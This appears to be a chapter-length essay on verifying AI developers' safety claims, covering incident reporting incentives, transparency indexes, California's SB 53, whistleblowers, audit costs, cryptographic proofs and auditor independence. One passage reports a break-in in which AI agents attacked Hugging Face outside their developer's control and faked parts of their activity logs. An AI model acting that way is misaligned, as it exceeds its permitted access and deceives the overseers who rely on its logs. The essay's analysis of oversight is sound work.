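Developers could learn a lot from each other's accidents, but the one that reports an accident bears most of the downside. Avin and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, made worse when a developer cannot trust its competitors to report similar incidents.

Suppose five developers each have one serious incident a year. Publishing a report benefits each of the other four developers by 2 units, because they can avoid the same mistake, but harms the publisher by 5 units through bad publicity. If all five report, each gains 8 and loses 5, for a net gain of 3. But a developer that stays silent while the other four report gains 8 and loses nothing, and since all five can reason this way, none of them reports.

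Avin and colleagues suggest that, until the law requires reporting, developers could report anonymously to a trusted third party with transparent procedures and a secure way to submit information. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not punish pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days.

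Anonymity might reduce a developer's loss from reporting an incident from 5 to 1, but a silent developer would still end up with 8 and one that reported with 7. The third party could remove this advantage by sharing reports only with developers that contribute. It would then have to check whether they were submitting their worst incidents or only harmless ones. Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a description of an unusual incident could identify the company.

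Anonymous reports could make AI safer without helping honest developers earn trust, since outsiders wouldn't know which developers had been honest. A legal duty to report, the other remedy Avin and colleagues discuss, can directly reduce the advantage of staying silent. If a regulator catches half of the developers that fail to report and fines each of them more than 10, a developer that would lose 5 by reporting does better to report.

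### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best long-running measure of what AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt or build products on. The index gives a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. These cover how the developer made the model, including its training data and computing power, as well as the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and what happens once people use it.

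Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third edition and compare it with the first two:

| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven developers, public documents for six |

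For the 2025 edition, two researchers independently scored every item and agreed 89.4% of the time. After resolving their disagreements, they sent the results to the developers, who could correct mistakes or disclose more. Their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

Transparency improved a lot in 2024, largely because developers were asked for information directly. They had to answer all 100 questions in a standard report, and on average they released new information on about 17 of them. This fits the idea that silence harms a developer more when everyone can see who refused to answer. But the effect didn't last. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) reports that the share of developers willing to prepare a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

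The fall in the average score probably exaggerates the decline in openness. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and many became stricter. Developers used to earn a point for any clear description of several of their model's abilities, but in 2025 they had to say which abilities they had specifically trained it to have. The group of developers also changed. Still, some developers did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training. It did not do so in 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores.

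Among the six developers in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 in the last year, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had scores in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one. If the unraveling argument held, we would expect more of them to raise their scores by disclosing more, since a developer in the middle should want to distinguish itself from those below it. The three highest scores went to companies that mainly sell to businesses. This would make sense if business customers are more likely than consumers to notice what a developer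 doesn't disclose, though these three companies may also have fewer secrets to protect.

Seven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part in 2025 and got no score. One said its team was too busy. The researchers scored six others without their cooperation. This discourages silence better than leaving companies unscored, because a company with no score can easily look better than one that scored 14.

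A high score also doesn't show that a product is safe. The index gives points for disclosing water use and cloud providers, which have little bearing on whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Most developers published some safety test results, but with too little detail for others to reproduce them. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

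### Late and missing system cards

System cards are more directly about safety, and in 2025 several important ones came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, labelled experimental, and published the first model card for it about three weeks later, when many people were already using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

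A delay of a few weeks matters because the card is supposed to help people decide whether to use the model. Customers who adopt a model on its first day have less reason to read a report that comes out three weeks later, and may find it expensive to switch if the report is bad. A company can also narrow a general promise by deciding what counts as a release or a frontier model, as the developers' explanations show. None of this proves that the missing results were bad, but OpenAI and Google could withhold or delay a card without obviously losing customers, so they had little reason to fear what buyers would infer.

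### What the reporting duties have produced

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish reports with new frontier models. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. This makes it easier for readers to notice omissions and ask about them, such as when a company withholds its cyberattack test results.

Outsiders have already used a developer's published safety rules to check its conduct. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group compared the release with OpenAI's published safety rules. Whether or not the accusation was right, the group could not have made that comparison if the rules had been secret.

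The law's confidential reports have given the public much less usable information. Large developers must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An analysis for the California Assembly defines catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the same office. The bill text published by the law firm Sidley exempts them from California's public records law, and the security company ObjectSecurity notes that the state doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summaries until 2027.

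As of December 2026, outsiders could not tell from official figures how many incidents developers had reported or whether they had left any out. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether the companies were following the law.

The first major test, the Hugging Face break-in, went badly. KQED reports that Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack of more than 17,000 automated actions days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that the incident fell outside SB 53. When a model escapes its developer's control, the law requires a report only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, but the law's clause on models that deceive their developers applies only if the deception shows a materially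 greater risk of catastrophe.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed. The collective action problem would explain this request. OpenAI had already faced the disadvantages of public disclosure, and a stricter law would make its competitors face them too when their models misbehaved. The request would also make sense if OpenAI had concluded that the law was inadequate.

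In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a law that covers incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Requiring reports of serious near misses would be a useful reform, because a legal duty that begins only after someone is hurt gives other developers little chance to prevent the first injury.

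### Whistleblowers as a check on silence

Hugging Face could expose the break-in because it was the victim. If the same models had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, people outside the company might not have known. Employees are often the only people who can reveal an internal incident. They can also reveal that a company skipped a test, which an auditor may miss if nobody recorded the decision.

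The risk of exposure makes silence less attractive. In the earlier market, where disclosure costs 10 and half the buyers ignore silence, a developer with a quality of 30 earns 20 by disclosing and about 37 by staying silent. If all its buyers would leave once an employee revealed what it had withheld, it would do better to disclose when it thought the chance of exposure was above about 45%. Few companies face such a high chance of exposure for any one omission. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to deter large concealments, because many employees know about them and exposure would cost the company more than its current sales.

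Employees who speak out about their company risk their jobs and sometimes a lot of money. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal.

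SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety posed by a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them each month on its response. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, and engineers in other departments who come across a hidden test result, may have to rely on more general employment law.

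European law protects a wider group. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. But it covers only reports of breaches of the law, so a European employee who sees a danger the Act does not address could be in the position the open letter described.

SB 53 protects employees who report to their managers, certain colleagues, the state attorney general or federal authorities. It doesn't specifically protect someone who goes to a journalist. This limits the damage from a mistaken or malicious accusation, and keeps dangerous technical details out of the press. But a justified report may never reach customers, who will see only an anonymised annual summary unless the authorities act against the company.

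## What verification costs and what it can reach

The possibility that an auditor or employee will expose a false claim deters a developer only if it would lose enough by exposure. A developer that cares only about money will avoid a false claim if:

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from the false claim

The chance of detection depends largely on how much outsiders can see. Letting them see more takes money and time, and puts secrets at risk. Some new techniques could make checking cheaper, but only for certain kinds of claim.

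### How much detection is enough

Suppose a developer could gain $100 million by falsely stating that it has finished its safety tests and releasing a model early. If the chance of detection is 30%, the loss when caught must exceed about $333 million for the lie to be unprofitable on average, since 30% of $333 million is $100 million. The loss includes fines, damages, lost customers and any of the gain the developer has to give back.

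| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter a $100 million lie |
|---|---|
| 0% | No loss is enough |
| 5% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion |
| 30% | $333 million |
| 60% | $167 million |
| 100% | $100 million |

Deeper access and heavier penalties can therefore substitute for each other. An auditor who raises the chance of detection from 30% to 60% by reading internal messages adds as much deterrence as a court that doubles the penalty. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that fines cost society little to impose, while detection takes staff, so in theory the cheapest policy is to check rarely and impose very heavy penalties.

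Even if a lie is certain to be detected, a penalty won't deter it when the developer loses less than it gains by lying. This is the weakness of SB 53's $1 million fines. Larger penalties also have limits, because a developer cannot lose more than it is worth and no penalty deters a lie that nobody can detect.

Very heavy penalties also make auditors' mistakes more expensive. If auditors wrongly accuse 2% of honest developers, a $2 billion penalty costs an honest developer $40 million on average, compared with about $7 million for a $333 million penalty. Honest developers would have good reason to refuse a voluntary audit on those terms.

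The condition also assumes that the developer knows its claim is false. Anthropic's wrong answer to METR about its training methods, for example, seems to have been an honest mistake. The threat of a large penalty might have made Anthropic check more carefully, or it might have made the company unwilling to answer.

### What audits cost, and who bears the cost

Auditing a frontier developer has no standard price, but comparable work gives a rough idea. Running tests can be fairly cheap. In 2025, researchers led by a Princeton University team spent about $40,000 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. Skilled people cost more. Ten specialists, each paid $400,000 a year, would cost $1 million for three months.

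The developer's own staff also have to find records and answer questions. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International put the average cost to large American companies at $4.36 million in the first year they had to have their internal financial controls audited, including staff time, outside help and extra auditors' fees.

A frontier developer could easily afford such sums, but delay could cost it far more. If a new model would bring in $4 billion a year, holding it back for 30 days would cost about $330 million in sales, some of which the developer may never recover. Customers would also have to wait for a product that may be safe. Auditors can shorten the delay by starting before the model is finished, but then they need access to unreleased work, which developers guard closely.

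Giving more people access to model weights increases the risk of a leak or theft. A theft would cost the developer money, and it could also harm the public if the thief misused the model. This risk is a real reason to limit how many people see the most sensitive material, though developers may exaggerate it to keep auditors out.

Like other fixed costs, the cost of verification is heaviest for small developers. In financial auditing, for comparison, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the smallest public companies typically paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid $0.13. Legislators could exempt small developers or require a lighter audit of them.

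Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. If an audit takes eight weeks and the developer updates its product every two, the report may describe a version that is already four updates old. They propose occasional deep reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the product itself. This costs less than repeating the whole audit after every update, but higher levels of assurance still cost more.

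Nobody knows how many people are qualified to audit AI developers, partly because there is no agreed qualification. The number needed may be fairly small at first. If each audit took ten specialists three months, auditing six developers twice a year would take 30 full-time specialists. But they would have to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and developers compete to hire the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations could subcontract or form consortia to cover all these subjects.

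### Techniques that could make checking cheaper

Six techniques could lower these costs or let auditors see more without exposing as much:

| Technique | What it can establish | Added cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure on-site review | What confidential records contain and what staff say about them | Mostly people's time | In use |
| Confidential computing | Which program ran on a protected chip | Usually a small slowdown | Commercially available, but open to physical attacks |
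| Zero-knowledge proof about a model's output | That a particular model produced a particular answer | From modest to very large, depending on the method | Working systems, mostly for small models |
| Proof of training | That training followed stated steps, or that the finished model reaches a stated score | Very large for every step; much smaller for a score | Research systems |
| Hardware records of computing use | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Probably small once installed | Ordinary logs exist; tamper-resistant ones are mostly proposals |
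| AI-assisted auditing | Which records deserve a closer look | Computing, plus people to check the results | In use, with frequent errors |

In a secure on-site review, auditors read sensitive material on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting some of it to a few of the auditors, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects the material well, but the auditors cannot take it away, so nobody else can easily check their reading of it.

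Confidential computing uses a chip that keeps data encrypted in memory and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. An auditor could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that this protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% on Nvidia's H100 chips.

However, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that users have to trust the chip's maker and the way it built the protection. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from Intel's protected hardware. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but it is still a serious weakness in an audit because the developer that might want to cheat often controls the building.

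### Proving what a model did

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. To use one, a developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights. If the developer later changes the weights, they will no longer match the fingerprint. When the model answers a question, the developer produces a proof that a model with this fingerprint produced that answer from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

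Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. The developer proves that each multiplication is correct by answering a series of random challenges. A developer that had altered the result would almost certainly get one wrong. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, the developer proves that each input and its output appear together in a table fixed in advance.

An auditor could test a model and publish its fingerprint, and customers could then confirm that their answers come from the model the auditor tested. A developer that quietly switched to a cheaper model could not produce valid proofs.

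A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. AI chips are fast because they work with short, approximate numbers, but proofs need exact arithmetic, often on much longer numbers, and must account for every intermediate result. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) this way would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments.

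That estimate assumes the developer repeats the whole procedure for every token. Xia and colleagues describe newer systems that prove a complete answer at once. One handles 174 tokens a minute, though only for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Attestable, a company that sells this technology, reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. These figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they are not directly comparable, but the computation needed for verification seems to be falling quickly.

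Developers can also accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that checks values along selected paths through the model instead of proving every step. It takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on the same 7-billion-parameter model, but the customer has to assume that a different model would produce noticeably different values on those paths.

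An auditor doesn't need a proof for every answer. If a developer used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, an auditor who checked 300 answers at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 803 seconds each, the proofs would take one graphics processor about 67 hours. The developer would have to record all its answers before it learned which ones the auditor had chosen. Frontier models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, so each proof would take longer, but random checks greatly reduce the number of proofs needed.

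### Proving how a developer trained a model

Proving every step of training is much harder. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training on a finished model) takes two to four minutes. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At three minutes a step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take three weeks. If the same ratio applied to a full training run that cost $100 million, the proof would cost $100 billion.

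*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes an approach that takes less computation than proving every training step. The developer proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor. For a 512-token text, proving took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for one about 100 times larger. The computation required doesn't depend on how long training lasted. But the proof doesn't show which data the developer used, so an auditor could not use it to settle whether a company had trained on private messages.

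Hardware records could help an auditor find a training run that the developer had not declared. A developer with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available over 90 days. If its declared training, research and customer service account for only 7 million, the auditor can ask about the other 2 million, which may be idle time or repairs.

A developer could edit ordinary logs, so in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) Yonadav Shavit proposes having the chips themselves save occasional snapshots of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the declared training runs. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so a developer that rented extra capacity through another company might escape notice.

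AI could help auditors read the large volume of records that developers keep. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that it could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Suppose a developer has a million documents, of which 20 reveal a problem. An AI system that flags 90% of the revealing documents and 1% of the others would find 18 of the 20, miss two, and raise about 10,000 false alarms. One person reading the flagged documents at five minutes each would need more than 800 hours, or about 20 weeks, though this is far less than reading all million would take. An auditor using a model made by the company under investigation would also need some assurance that the model was not biased in the company's favour.

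### Whether the test was a good one

Even perfect cryptography cannot show that a developer ran the right test. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 20% on a biology test and its model scores 12%. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm the score without revealing the questions or the weights, but it could not show that the questions covered the difficult steps in making a weapon, that 20% was a sensible limit, or that a more skilful tester would not have got the model to score 60%.

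The developer could also test ten versions of the model and publish a proof for the safest one. An auditor could prevent this by making the developer commit in advance to the version it will release. But someone has to think of that rule and anticipate other tricks. Someone also has to judge whether managers took the result seriously, which may depend on a conversation with no digital record.

These techniques can therefore make deception almost certain to be detected in some claims but leave it unlikely to be detected in others. A developer that wanted to mislead people would have less reason to falsify a score and more reason to choose an easy test and report the score truthfully. Auditors would benefit most from faster technical checks if they used the time saved on questions that need judgement.

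### When the evidence has to stay secret

Sometimes the evidence for a claim is dangerous. In March 2026, Google researchers announced that a future quantum computer could break a widely used form of encryption with far fewer resources than experts had thought. Publishing the method would have helped attackers, so *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) instead presented a zero-knowledge proof that the researchers had designed the necessary quantum circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would carry out. The proof covered tests of the secret circuits on inputs the researchers could not freely choose.

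The proof had a flaw. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan used it to "prove" that the attack could work without a type of operation it actually requires. Google corrected the proof in April, but its algorithm had stayed secret only a few days. Outsiders could find the mistake because Google had published the proof, even though it had withheld the method.

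Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders much less to check in December 2026. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

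Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists it was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not identify them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

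This is useful evidence because the agency employs people who can judge such a claim, and it would embarrass itself by endorsing a false one. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already warned about the discoveries, so how much the British confirmation adds depends on whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and each agency would confirm 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The NSA's confirmation raises the outsider's confidence to about 90%. An independent British confirmation would raise it to 99%, but if the British agency only repeated what the NSA had told it, confidence should stay at about 90%. Whitehouse's published remarks don't make clear which happened.

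Both companies are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Moving early is expensive, so they would be unlikely to do it to support a trivial or invented result. Their plans are weaker evidence of how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies might want to move early even if a practical attack were years away.

Outsiders learned very little on other points. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the US government had explained whether the weaknesses break the affected algorithms or only make them somewhat less secure than experts thought. Without that explanation, people online claimed that banks might be days or weeks from disaster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week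 of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

The companies also said they reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly", but the public cannot check this without the dates. At almost no cost, a developer in this position could publish a fingerprint of its written findings on the day it reports them. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the method, but once the developer could safely publish the findings, anyone could confirm that it had them on that date.

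Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, a common encryption standard. The next day Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, published a detailed commentary, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). The December statement describes cryptographic systems as earning trust by "surviving repeated attempts to break them". Outside cryptographers could test the July results in this way, but not the December ones. Secrecy may well have been right in December, since publishing an attack on algorithms in use could expose people before they had time to switch. But it left the public relying on the companies and the two agencies.

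### The confidential American testing framework

The US government has also kept secret the rules it uses to review AI models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that allows developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the NSA director leads the decision on which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that so much discretion could let the government punish companies it is in conflict with.

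Officials finished the detailed framework by August 1. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

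On October 30 the government refused to release records on the AI testing framework, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

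A coalition of 28 groups from left and right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), had asked Trump in a letter to publish the framework. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security, but argue that the public should see the standards and how the process works. They also warn that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A small developer that has not read the rules cannot prepare for the review as its larger rivals can.

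The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers could get ideas from a detailed list of the abilities it fears. The White House also describes the process as a way to share advanced models for cyber defence, and denies that it is overseeing all new models. But none of this justifies hiding who decides, how long a review takes, whether a developer can appeal, or what the government does when a model fails.

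To make sense of a review's result, outsiders need to know at least what the review was meant to check. If a developer announced only that its model had passed the government's review, outsiders could not tell whether officials had searched hard for dangerous abilities or had mainly wanted early access for the government's own cyber defences. The government could publish the rules for reviews and keep the tests secret, with an inspector general or a congressional committee checking that officials followed the rules. The public would still have to trust whoever did the checking, but it would know what they were supposed to check.

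## Whether the auditors can be trusted

Auditing asks outsiders to trust the auditor instead of the developer, but most of them cannot check the auditor's work either. This helps only if they have better reasons to trust the auditor, and in several industries it turned out that they did not. An auditor can do a bad job without lying, by skipping a difficult test, accepting an explanation it should have questioned, or choosing milder words for the summary.

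### How a developer can influence its auditor

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for ten years. A harsh report that ends the relationship would cost the auditor $10 million. If there is only a 5% chance that anyone would discover a softened report, the auditor would have to lose more than $200 million on discovery for an honest report to be more profitable, and a small audit firm doesn't have that much to lose.

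Contracts can forbid fees that depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. In finance, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers, all paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

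A developer also has other kinds of influence:

- Scope: OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for METR's first assessment, which covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a problem in another run would fall outside the assessment.
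- Access: the developer decides what evaluators see and when. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier. (Apollo, one of OpenAI's four assessors, specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers.)
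- Renewal: the developer can decline to invite an evaluator back. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs access to the next model.
- Publication: Anthropic could veto one of METR's reviews in 2026. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is less restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

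### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that such pressure corrupts audits, and that better rules can reduce it, comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, plants in the state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator.

Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, despite safeguards that were strong on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees.

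Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
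- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers made surprise measurements at a sample of these plants too.

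Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors seemed to be inventing numbers that would not attract attention, since 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. This made favourable reports much more reliable. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit when only about 56% were, so at most two in three favourable reports were true. The same calculation for the new rules gives about nine in ten.

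Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules than at those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

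The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Honest audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

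The experiment shows that the new rules worked as a package, but not how much random assignment, pooled pay or repeat measurements each contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The evidence on the bonus for accuracy is weaker. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, since an auditor that nobody checked could have taken the extra money without reporting more accurately.

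Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with auditors. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment from 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee.

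Repeat checks would be harder in AI because two competent teams can reasonably disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, while two teams that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second team could still rerun the first team's tests and check whether the first team had ignored important records. AI evaluators also mostly lack the backing that auditors had in Gujarat, where plants that refused an audit risked closure.

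### Audits, ratings and certificates that failed

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was partly checking work it had helped to design, and a strict audit would have put both fees at risk.

Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for three of those years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank in Singapore that supposedly held much of the money. Brundage and colleagues blame both scandals partly on dependence on large clients, but EY also failed to make the basic check of asking the bank.

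Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid the agencies to rate them, and could take their business to a more generous agency. According to the official US inquiry, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Bad assumptions about house prices explain much of this, and an honest agency could have made them too. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the conflict of interest also affected ratings. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

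The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of its checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself. Two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The FAA could not match industry salaries, and it did not understand the flight-control software behind the crashes well enough to see how dangerous it was.

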